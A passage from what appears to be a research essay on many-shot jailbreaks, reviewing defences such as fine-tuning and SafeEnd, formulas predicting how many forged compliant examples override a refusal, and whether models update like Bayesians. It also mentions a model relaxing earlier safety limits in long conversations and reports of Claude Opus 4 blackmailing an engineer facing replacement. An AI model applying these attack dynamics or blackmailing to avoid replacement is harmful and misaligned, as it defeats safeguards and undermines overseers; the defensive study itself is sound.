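The first defence was to clean the input. Chat models rely on special markers to tell a user's words from the assistant's, and the company hosting a model can strip these markers out of any text that a user submits. An attacker then has to use improvised labels, and the model is less likely to mistake the forged replies for its own. The second defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, including forged conversations that ended with a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the forged conversations used the real markers and half used improvised ones. The rest of the training data was ordinary chats and some number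 puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

Two language models judged whether the replies were appropriate. With 48 insulting examples in the prompt, they approved 3% to 4% of the original model's replies and 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On one set of harmful questions, fine-tuning raised the approval rate from about 55% to 98%. Cleaning the input alone raised the rate to 99% or more for the harmful questions, but only to between 27% and 46% for the insults, depending on the judge. With both defences, the rate for insults was 98% to 99%.

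The slopes changed too, which Ackerman and Panickssery say conflicts with the earlier findings. After fine-tuning, more examples no longer made insults more likely, and the same was true of two sets of harmful questions that weren't used in training. They attribute this to the improvised labels in the training data, because the fine-tuned model didn't generalise without them. They suspect that input cleaning worked partly because the model was weak. A small model may not recognise a conversation with unfamiliar labels, but a larger one might.

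The result is also less complete than it appears from the approval rates. On the harmful questions that the researchers used in training, the slope became shallower but did not reach zero. They project that jailbreaks would begin again at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens, but their tests stopped at 8,192 tokens. It is therefore unclear whether the exponent stays near zero on the flatter datasets or the curve starts to fall again in much longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might then be enough to fix the problem.

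There was little sign that this defence damaged in-context learning in general, although Anil and colleagues had feared that any defence of this kind would. When given examples of an unexplained rule for labelling strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, the fine-tuned model worked out the rule as well as the original did. It also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model had become less likely to explain things and make lists.

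Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own by adding signals to its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Every version was either too weak to stop the jailbreaks or so strong that it also disrupted the model's normal use of the context.

### Adding text to the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add text to the user's prompt. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this on a 205-shot prompt that requested deceptive content. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding a warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts. Anil and colleagues did not test how the warning affected responses to ordinary requests.

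The warning may have worked better than the refusal examples because of what it said or because of where it stood in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that position matters a great deal. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses it. They tried this exchange at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the attacker's examples and after the final request.

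| Added text | Position | Model | Success without defence | Success with defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Before the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 54% | Anil and colleagues |
| Warning | Before and after the prompt | Claude 2.0 | 61% | 2% | Anil and colleagues |
| One refusal | Start | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 58.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| One refusal | Middle | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 42.5% | Chen and colleagues |
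| One refusal | End | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | Chen and colleagues |

One refusal at the end lowered the success rate far more than ten refusals in the older defence, which left it at 55.0%. The warning on Claude 2.0 may therefore have owed much of its effect to the part that came last, although Anil and colleagues' comparison isn't enough to tell. The result is hard to explain if every example is an independent piece of evidence, because a refusal would then count the same wherever it stood, and one refusal could hardly outweigh 32 examples of compliance. Chen and colleagues instead explain it by how examples shift the model's activations.

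SafeEnd also worked on other models. The attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another test with up to 256 shots, the rate stayed at or below 4.2% on each of four models. The undefended rates are somewhat doubtful, however, because the main results give 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 shots, while elsewhere the paper gives the same figures for 64 and 256 shots respectively. The drop is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion, but it makes the figures a poor basis for estimating an exponent.

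The extra exchange after the user's request had only small side effects in these tests. Llama's score on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on each of two benchmarks. Qwen's rate doubled on one of those benchmarks, from 1.6% to 3.2%. By comparison, one method of fine-tuning Llama for safety in long conversations still left the many-shot success rate at 25.0% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one benchmark.

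### What is known about newer models

Many-shot jailbreaks still worked after 2024, although their success rates have fallen on some of the newer models. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, remained vulnerable to them after several rounds of safety training, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below those for the small open models in the same tests.

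Two results for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, seem to conflict. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that attacks using a few plain harmful questions and answers as examples had a 0% success rate. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 and five open models that accept images as well as text, and found that the success rate rose with the number of harmful examples on all seven. Including harmless examples in the same prompt lowered it.

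The two studies used different attacks, so both can be right. A high intercept would also produce a zero in a few-shot test. In the invented example, the model with C = 20 would give the harmful reply about once in 22,000 attempts at four shots, and nearly a third of the time at 256. A tester has to vary the number of examples over a wide range, and preferably look at the probabilities as well as the replies, to find out whether training has flattened the curve or only raised its starting point.

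Developers' own safety reports may not include such a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its table of contents lists no evaluation of many-shot attacks. It does give results for single harmful requests. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without any standing instructions from the developer, and to 99.53% with the instructions that Anthropic uses on claude.ai. The grading was deliberately strict, and Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring that it adds to the public product.

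Longer conversations were harder for the model. Anthropic had another model play a user who gradually pushes towards a harmful outcome, and counted a conversation as a success only if the model being tested behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the model succeeded in 60% of conversations without standing instructions and 94% with them. On child safety, it succeeded in 84% without them and 100% with them. Each topic had its own grading rules, so these rates can't be compared across topics or with the rates for single requests.

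Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. Anthropic describes sustaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement. The model wrote its own replies in these conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how many forged examples it would take to overcome a refusal.

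## Can the tipping point be predicted?

The factory inspector can divide the starting distance of 9.21 by the 1.10 that each reading adds, and so predict that the ninth "fault" reading will make a fault more likely than not. If shots affect a language model similarly, a developer should be able to do the same calculation for a refusal. The result would be the refusal's *crossover point*, the number of shots at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the trained one.

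### Is there always a tipping point?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that there is one for any behaviour to which a model gives some probability, provided that certain assumptions hold. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

$$P(\text{text}) = w\,P_{\text{bad}}(\text{text}) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}(\text{text})$$

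The weight w (α in the paper) is the bad source's share of the mixture before any prompt. Training can make w tiny. But the mixture is over whole texts, so a prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule, according to how probable the prompt is under each source.

The proof also needs the two sources to stay distinguishable. In text from the bad source, each new sentence must favour that source by more than β nats on average, however much text came before. This is the same kind of average as the inspector's 0.55 nats per test. And the bad source must stay bad whatever it reads. On a scale from −1 for very bad sentences to +1 for very good ones, its average score can't rise above some negative number. Some prompt of the following length, in sentences, then brings the whole model's average score to within ε of that number, or below it:

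$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

The first term is the inspector's sum, the starting distance divided by the evidence per sentence. The other two terms account for the takeover having to be almost complete. The distance depends on the logarithm of w, so training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats. If each sentence provides 5 nats of evidence, an attacker could make that up with one or two more sentences.

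Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that, for traits such as agreeableness, ln(1/w) might lie between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. The bad source would start with a weight between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even so, with ε at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of only two to seven sentences.

Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt for the ordinary chat version. They used the first few sentences to estimate that the tipping point would come after about three, and the chat model did lose its good behaviour at about that length. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The change came far sooner than in the many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0, where five examples had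 no effect. The trait, the model and the way of writing the prompt all differed, so the short lengths don't apply to refusals of harmful requests.

In a real conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. A refusal favours the good source, and Wolf and colleagues prove that a user then needs extra text to outweigh each well-behaved reply. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker doesn't need this extra text because they write the assistant's replies as well.

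### Cromwell's rule

The proof fails if w is exactly zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Dennis Lindley (1980) pointed out that a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Lindley found this unreasonably rigid and proposed that nobody should give zero probability to anything logически possible. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. If a hypothesis is true and its prior is above zero, enough data can make it almost certain. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that a probability of zero lies at minus infinity on the log-odds scale.

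Lindley was advising scientists who want to learn from experience, but a developer may want a model's refusals to be this rigid. Ordinary training can't make them so, because the last step of a standard language model gives every token some positive probability. Some services discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this doesn't remove a token that an attacker's examples have made likely.

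However, a trained behaviour could also hold when the prior isn't zero. The proof assumes that each further sentence keeps supplying evidence, but real shots add less evidence as their number grows. Suppose the first shot adds 1 nat, the second a quarter of a nat, the third a ninth, and so on. Even infinitely many shots would then add less than 1.65 nats in total, and a disposition that started at −9.21 would never tip. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to some cases in which the evidence fades, but it can't cover cases in which the total stays below the starting distance. Whether a particular refusal has a tipping point therefore depends on how quickly the evidence from each shot shrinks, which has to be measured.

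### A formula for the crossover

Bigelow and colleagues build the loss of value into the inspector's sum. Let b be the log-odds of the demonstrated persona before any examples. If every shot counted equally, N shots would add an amount proportional to N. But Anil and colleagues had found that a model's surprise at each further example falls as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the value of the nth shot fall in the same way, in proportion to n to the power −α. Adding up N such shots gives approximately

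$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}\;=\;\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

for α below 1. The discount comes from observed learning curves. Bayes' rule alone would not produce it, because each example is equally good evidence for the persona.

They also changed the models from the inside, with a technique called *activation steering*. For each persona, they compared a model's average activations at one layer when the answer matched the persona and when it didn't. The difference is a direction, and adding m times that direction to the activations pushes the model towards the persona (or away from it, if m is negative). If the model represents the persona along a straight line, each unit of m shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount a, whatever the prompt contains. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior. Together:

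$$\text{log-odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, suppose a model without steering (m = 0) starts at b = −9.21, as the inspector did, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These values are invented. The crossover point is 9.21 squared, or about 85 shots. If b were −4.61, half as far from zero, the prior probability would be about 1% instead of 0.01%, and the crossover point would be about 21 shots.

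| Shots | Probability of the demonstrated behaviour, b = −9.21 | Probability of the demonstrated behaviour, b = −4.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 21 | 1% | 49% |
| 64 | 23% | 97% |
| 85 | 50% | 99% |
| 256 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Halving the distance cuts the number of shots needed to a quarter, because when α is 0.5 the evidence grows as the square root of the number of shots. Steering that added 4.61 to the log-odds would have the same effect as the weaker prior, while steering that subtracted 4.61 would delay the crossover from 85 shots to 191.

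The predicted crossover is even more sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would move the crossover from 85 shots to 257, so a modest error in estimating it can make a forecast badly wrong. (A larger α means slower learning in this formula, but a larger exponent in Anil and colleagues' power law meant faster learning.) The formula also implies that training γ down to zero would be a better defence than lowering the prior, because there would then be no crossover at any length. The flat curves that Ackerman and Panickssery measured after fine-tuning look more like the result of a zero γ than of a lower prior.

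An alarm set at the crossover point would also come late. In the first column of probabilities, the model already shows the demonstrated behaviour in 1% of attempts at 21 shots, a hundred times as often as with no examples, so an attacker who can keep retrying doesn't need to reach 85 shots. A developer could use the same formula to set a stricter limit, by solving for the number of shots at which the log-odds reach −4.6 (a probability of 1%) instead of zero.

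### How well the formula fits

The main tests used five personas that chat models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't match it just by agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model, so they didn't have to judge long replies.

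For each persona, they varied the number of shots from 0 to 128 and the steering across 29 strengths. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination, then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicted their results from the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points.

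These figures are impressive for four parameters, but they come from an easier task than forecasting a jailbreak. When the formula predicted the results for a missing steering strength, it had already been fitted to the full range of shots at other strengths. It wasn't tested on predicting a model's behaviour after 100 shots from its answers after 10. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, since crossover forecasts that were always double the true value would still correlate perfectly with it. Many of the measured probabilities lie on a long plateau near 100%, which makes a high overall correlation easier to reach, so the crossover correlation is the more informative of the two.

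The formula held up on other models and tasks, with some variation:

| Test | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 | not given |
| Financial news with swapped labels | 0.96 | not given |

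Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. That fits Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster from their context. The task with swapped labels had three possible answers, but the formula still treated it as a choice between two ways of labelling. A real conversation could pull a model towards several characters at once, and Bigelow and colleagues list such cases as future work.

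The formula failed beyond a certain steering strength, where the answers drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

For monitoring individual prompts, the formula's most serious limit is probably that it fits the average over many sequences of examples better than it fits single sequences. Two prompts with 40 shots each may contain examples of very different strength, so one can tip the model well before the other. A forecast that is right for the average prompt could still miss an attacker who picks the most effective examples.

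### What training changes

The formula leaves open whether training changes only the starting point or also what the model has learned about the unwanted behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, designed a law whose terms separate the two. After n examples of some task, the probability that the model gives to another example of it is

$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+\,(P_+)^{Kn+1}+\rho_-\,(P_-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,(P_+)^{Kn}+\rho_-\,(P_-)^{Kn}}$$

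Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task and ρ₋ that of the alternatives. P₊ is the probability of one example if the demonstrated task is the right one, and P₋ is its probability otherwise. K is a *learning-efficiency coefficient*, which has nothing to do with the floor K in the power law. It says how many full Bayesian updates one example is worth. The posterior log-odds of the demonstrated task are then

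$$\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}+K\,n\,\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}$$

With the inspector's values (a prior of 0.0001, P₊ = 0.75, P₋ = 0.25 and K = 1), the probability of another "fault" reading starts at 25% and levels off at 75%, with the crossover at the ninth reading. If K were 0.1, ten readings would count as one and the crossover would come at the 84th. Training that only lowers ρ₊ delays the change but leaves the final level, P₊, unchanged.

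Arora and colleagues first tried this on small models whose training they controlled completely. They trained models of up to 114 million parameters on artificial text devised by Xie and colleagues, drawn in equal shares from five random processes. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be given the equal shares, and longer examples gave a higher K. These checks suggest that the terms measure something like what their names imply.

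They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes and tried to bring the others back with examples. A small amount of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, so the examples could still restore the suppressed processes. With more fine-tuning, P₊ for those processes fell as well. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppression held.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make one more probable relative to the other, lowered P₊ for all five processes, including the favoured one, because it rewards only the difference between the two texts' probabilities. It also changed the shape of the learning curve, and every law the researchers tried fitted worse as DPO went on. A forecasting formula that works on a model before DPO may therefore not work afterwards.

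Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, which has only been pretrained, and Instruct, which has also been post-trained. Instruct had a lower prior for harmful compliance and for the three dark personality traits. With enough examples, though, the posterior probability of the demonstrated behaviour approached 100% in both versions. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the behaviour.

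The researchers' own fitted values don't quite support "merely". In the jailbreak prompts, every sample answer began with "Here is how", and the researchers measured the probability of those words. P₊ was 0.85 for Base and 0.39 for the safety-trained Instruct, so even after the examples had fully taken effect, Instruct would begin that way less than half as often as Base. The measurement can't show whether the other replies would be refusals or compliant answers with a different opening. K rose from 0.015 in Base to 0.035 in Instruct, so each example counted for more than twice as many updates in Instruct.

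Wolf and colleagues found a similar hint in Llama 2, where they estimated β to be about five times as high for the chat version as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each bad sentence in a prompt becomes stronger evidence. If so, a developer who measured only the drop in the prior would overestimate how much longer an attack had to be.

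### Forecasting from the first few shots

A useful forecast would need only a short and harmless test. Arora and colleagues tried forecasting from limited data on the small artificial models before any fine-tuning. They fitted each law to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicted the remaining 95%. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.049 for the Bayesian law and 0.062 for the power law. Two more flexible curves had larger errors, 0.081 and 0.114.

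The Bayesian law lost its advantage with more data. When both laws were fitted to the first 10% of the curve, the power law was more accurate for the three largest of the five model sizes tested. The Bayesian law may be the better choice when there are very few measurements, but the evidence for that is a small difference in accuracy on artificial text.

The researchers' tests on real models measured only how well each law could fit a complete curve. They used six sets of questions and seven instruction-tuned models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.160 for a logistic curve (a general S-shaped curve with no Bayesian interpretation), 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences were not statistically significant. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any one of these laws,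 and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

The averages also hide a large gap between tasks. The laws work best on yes-or-no questions about personality and worst on jailbreak prompts, the attack that developers most want to forecast. The Bayesian law's error was never more than 0.11 on the personality questions, but on the jailbreak prompts it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B, where the typical error was larger than the probability being predicted. The other laws did about as badly on the jailbreak prompts. These errors may be large partly because harmful replies were rare, which makes any given error larger relative to the mean.

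The two laws can fit the same data so far and still forecast very different tipping points. In Arora and colleagues' law, every shot adds the same amount to the log-odds, while in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, each shot adds less than the one before. Suppose a tester measures log-odds of −9.21 with no shots and −4.63 after 21. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 42 shots, while a square-root curve reaches it at 85.

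One more measurement, at ten shots, would distinguish the straight line from the square-root curve, since the line gives a probability of 0.09% there and the curve gives 0.24%. This difference would be visible in the model's probabilities but hard to detect by counting sampled replies. Neither group has checked whether measurements like these, from the first few shots on a real chatbot, correctly predict its tipping point.

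## Do language models update enough like Bayesians?

The formulas for the tipping point fit many models' answers fairly well, but so does a logistic curve with no Bayesian meaning. This hardly matters when describing a curve already measured, but it matters more for a monitor that applies the statisticians' checks to new prompts. Several of those checks assume that a model responds to text roughly according to Bayes' rule.

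### What the checks assume

The inspector's calculation needs fixed prior odds. If the odds of a fault were 1 to 9,999 under one wording of the question and 1 to 50 under another, the inspector couldn't work out how many readings would bring them to even. Similarly, a model's prior probability of refusing should not depend much on incidental wording.

The order of the evidence shouldn't matter either, unless the order itself carries information. Ten "fault" readings add the same 10.99 nats in any order. Statisticians call data *exchangeable* when its order doesn't matter. Unrelated shots are exchangeable, but the turns of a real conversation often aren't.

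Finally, predictions should not drift on average. Suppose someone tosses a coin after giving every possible bias the same prior probability. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next toss, so six heads in eight tosses give 0.70. Another head would raise this to 8/11, or 0.727, and a tail would lower it to 7/11, or 0.636. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new predictions average 0.70 × 0.727 + 0.30 × 0.636, which is 0.70 again. In general, if pₙ is the prediction after n tosses,

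$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+k}\mid \text{first } n \text{ tosses}\big]=p_n$$

This is the *martingale property*. Someone who could foresee that their estimate was going to rise should raise it now.

A Bayesian therefore learns nothing by inventing the next toss. But if a language model wrote the ninth toss itself, then predicted heads with probability 0.80 after writing a head and 0.64 after writing a tail, its average prediction would be 0.75. Its prediction would have shifted without any new evidence. In a long conversation, much of the context is the model's own replies, so a monitor that attributes every shift to the user's text relies on the martingale property.

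### Coin tosses and favourite authors

Xie and colleagues proved that examples can single out a hidden concept. Their proof shows which answer becomes most likely as the number of examples grows without limit, but not how far each example should move the probabilities, which a monitor would need. In their experiments on artificial text, small networks did better with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. The theory does not cover two other results: accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few.

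Coin tosses allow a stricter test, because the right answer is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that small open models assigned to heads under fifty wordings of the prompt. Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling the models how often the coin landed heads had little effect on those without post-training, whose probability of heads mostly stayed between 60% and 80%. Showing the models tosses worked better, and three were enough to improve the predictions considerably, although some error remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the departures from Bayes' rule come mainly from miscalibrated priors rather than faulty updates.

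That would help a monitor, because a developer can measure a wrong starting point and correct for it. But another of their experiments makes the updates look less Bayesian. They showed models 100 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every toss equally, didn't fully explain the predictions. A version that multiplied the weight of everything earlier by a discount γ before adding each new toss fitted much better. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their fitted values.

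| Model | Fitted γ | Weight of a toss ten steps back | Most that all tosses together can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 28% | 8.4 tosses |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.05% | 1.9 tosses |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.08% | 2.0 tosses |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | under 0.001% | 1.4 tosses |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 2.5% | 3.2 tosses |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 39% | 11.2 tosses |

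Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but a model whose estimate rests on the equivalent of two tosses accumulates hardly any evidence. Some forgetting is sensible when the coin changes halfway through, so the models might forget less with a coin that stays the same.

A steep discount would help to explain why one refusal at the end of a prompt outweighed 32 examples of compliance in the SafeEnd experiments. At a γ of 0.47, all the earlier examples together count for slightly less than the last one. But the same discount would make additional examples irrelevant after the first few, whereas many-shot jailbreaks keep getting stronger as the number of examples rises into the hundreds, so the γ values for coins can't simply be applied to refusals.

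In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested how models update on ordinary sentences. For example, they measured how far "I prefer reading social observers" shifts a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. They calculated the correct shift from the probabilities the model gave that sentence when each author was the favourite, and compared it with the actual shift. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen models tested, and it generally rose with model size.

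The shifts were less than half as large as they should have been, with slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. A constant shortfall would be harmless, because the learning-efficiency coefficient in Arora and colleagues' law could account for it. Even the best models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, which is more worrying. These models had no post-training and at most 15 billion parameters.

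The shortfall also varies between models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven post-trained models the result of one coin toss per turn. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%. Smaller models could also give visibly different predictions when the same tosses arrived in a single message. A developer would therefore have to calibrate an evidence count separately for each model, and perhaps for each way of delivering the text.

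### When a model's own output moves it

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property directly on six models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 coin tosses, had it write many continuations of 25 or 100 tosses, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian program given the same task. They checked whether the average of the invented tosses stayed level, and whether an invented toss helped to predict changes among the tosses after it, which it can't do under the martingale property. They also checked whether a model's uncertainty about the coin shrank at the right rate as it saw more real tosses.

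With 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian program's range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. On draws from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on invented patient records that linked a symptom to a disease. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

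A failure over a long run is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it may seem. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayes' rule at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues make a similar point, and they limited the runs and removed outliers to allow for it. The cause of a failure hardly matters for a monitor, though, because the model also has many chances to depart from the rule in a long conversation.

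Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found drift at the start of a run instead. In *From Drift to Coherence*, they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off, so they describe the violation as largely temporary. But the probabilities can level off at the wrong values. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 50% with repeated answering, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Starting the run with five independently drawn answers restored the 78%. So a refusal rate that has levelled off late in a conversation may not be the rate that training produced.

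### Does the error matter?

Language models change their predictions when someone reorders exchangeable examples, which an exact Bayesian would not do. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept this but argue that the useful question is how much accuracy the models lose as a result. After 256 random zeros and ones, the predictions of Qwen2.5 7B were on average 0.020 bits worse than a Bayesian's, and those of the 14B version 0.011 bits worse. (These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero.) Much of the order effect came from how the model encodes position. Restarting the position numbers within each example reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21.

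An average like this can hide the errors that matter most for refusals. Suppose the correct probability of a harmful reply is 0.01% and the model's is 1%. The model would comply 100 times as often as it should, but the error by this measure would be only 0.014 bits, less than the average for Qwen2.5 7B.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that, when evidence came as ordinary prose, paraphrased repetitions of a document often moved models about as much as separate documents did. A Bayesian would barely update on a paraphrase of something already in the context, so a monitor that discounted repeats would underestimate their effect. The same study found that evidence supporting a model's prior belief did more to preserve that belief when it came first, whereas the models in the coin experiments gave most weight to what came last. A monitor would therefore need a different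 correction for order in each setting.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, point out that a current prediction doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give a probability of 0.50, but another head raises the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues define a prediction's *weight* as the number of new observations it is worth. They measured it by adding new tosses and seeing how far the prediction moved.

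Sixty-four coin tosses should have had a weight of 64 in each of nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the tosses were listed one by one, their weight ranged from 20 to 53 across models. When they were summarised as a count of heads and tails, it ranged from 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models reasoned in writing and wrote down the counts before answering, the weight was between 58 and 67 in either format, but their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

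This also complicates the idea, used in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, that activation steering changes the prior. Li and colleagues steered two 8B models to make the prediction they would have made after seeing a record of tosses, but sixteen new tosses then undid the effect. Steering that restores a refusal in the current reply may likewise give little protection against the next few shots.

### Other explanations of many-shot jailbreaks

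Chen and colleagues, who developed SafeEnd, describe a many-shot jailbreak as *implicit fine-tuning*, meaning that reading harmful examples changes the model's computation much as training on them would, but only while they remain in the context. The idea builds on *Learning without training* (2025), in which Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved that, in a standard building block of language models, adding a context has the same effect on the output as leaving the context out and slightly changing some of the weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves models trained on language to future work.

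That equivalence doesn't show that the change in weights is the one that training on the examples would produce. Chen and colleagues' main evidence is that, as the number of shots increased from 1 to 16, the activations for a fixed harmful request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. Accumulating Bayesian evidence could produce the same movement. Their derivation doesn't show which process occurred either, because it starts by writing the effect of the context as a training step. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared examples in the context with actual training on LLaMA 7B. The two changed the model's outputs differently and differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples, so the researchers call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

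If implicit fine-tuning is the right explanation, a monitor that counts compliant examples would miss differences in how strongly each one affects the model. An example's effect would depend on the model's state when it reached that example, so the same forty examples could be harmless in one order and dangerous in another. Training can also change behaviour that the examples never show, so some examples might weaken refusals without looking like evidence of compliance, and the monitor would not count them.

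Context length is another possible cause. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that long contexts can weaken refusals even when the text is no evidence for the bad behaviour. An evidence count would miss this effect, because such text adds nothing to the log-odds.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. SafeEnd's extra refusal made the prompts longer but the attacks weaker, and *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* found that harmless examples also weakened attacks. But if length and evidence both contribute, a count calibrated on short prompts would predict the crossover too late in long ones. A developer could allow for this by using refusals after ordinary text of the same length as the baseline.

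### If the Bayesian picture is only a curve fit

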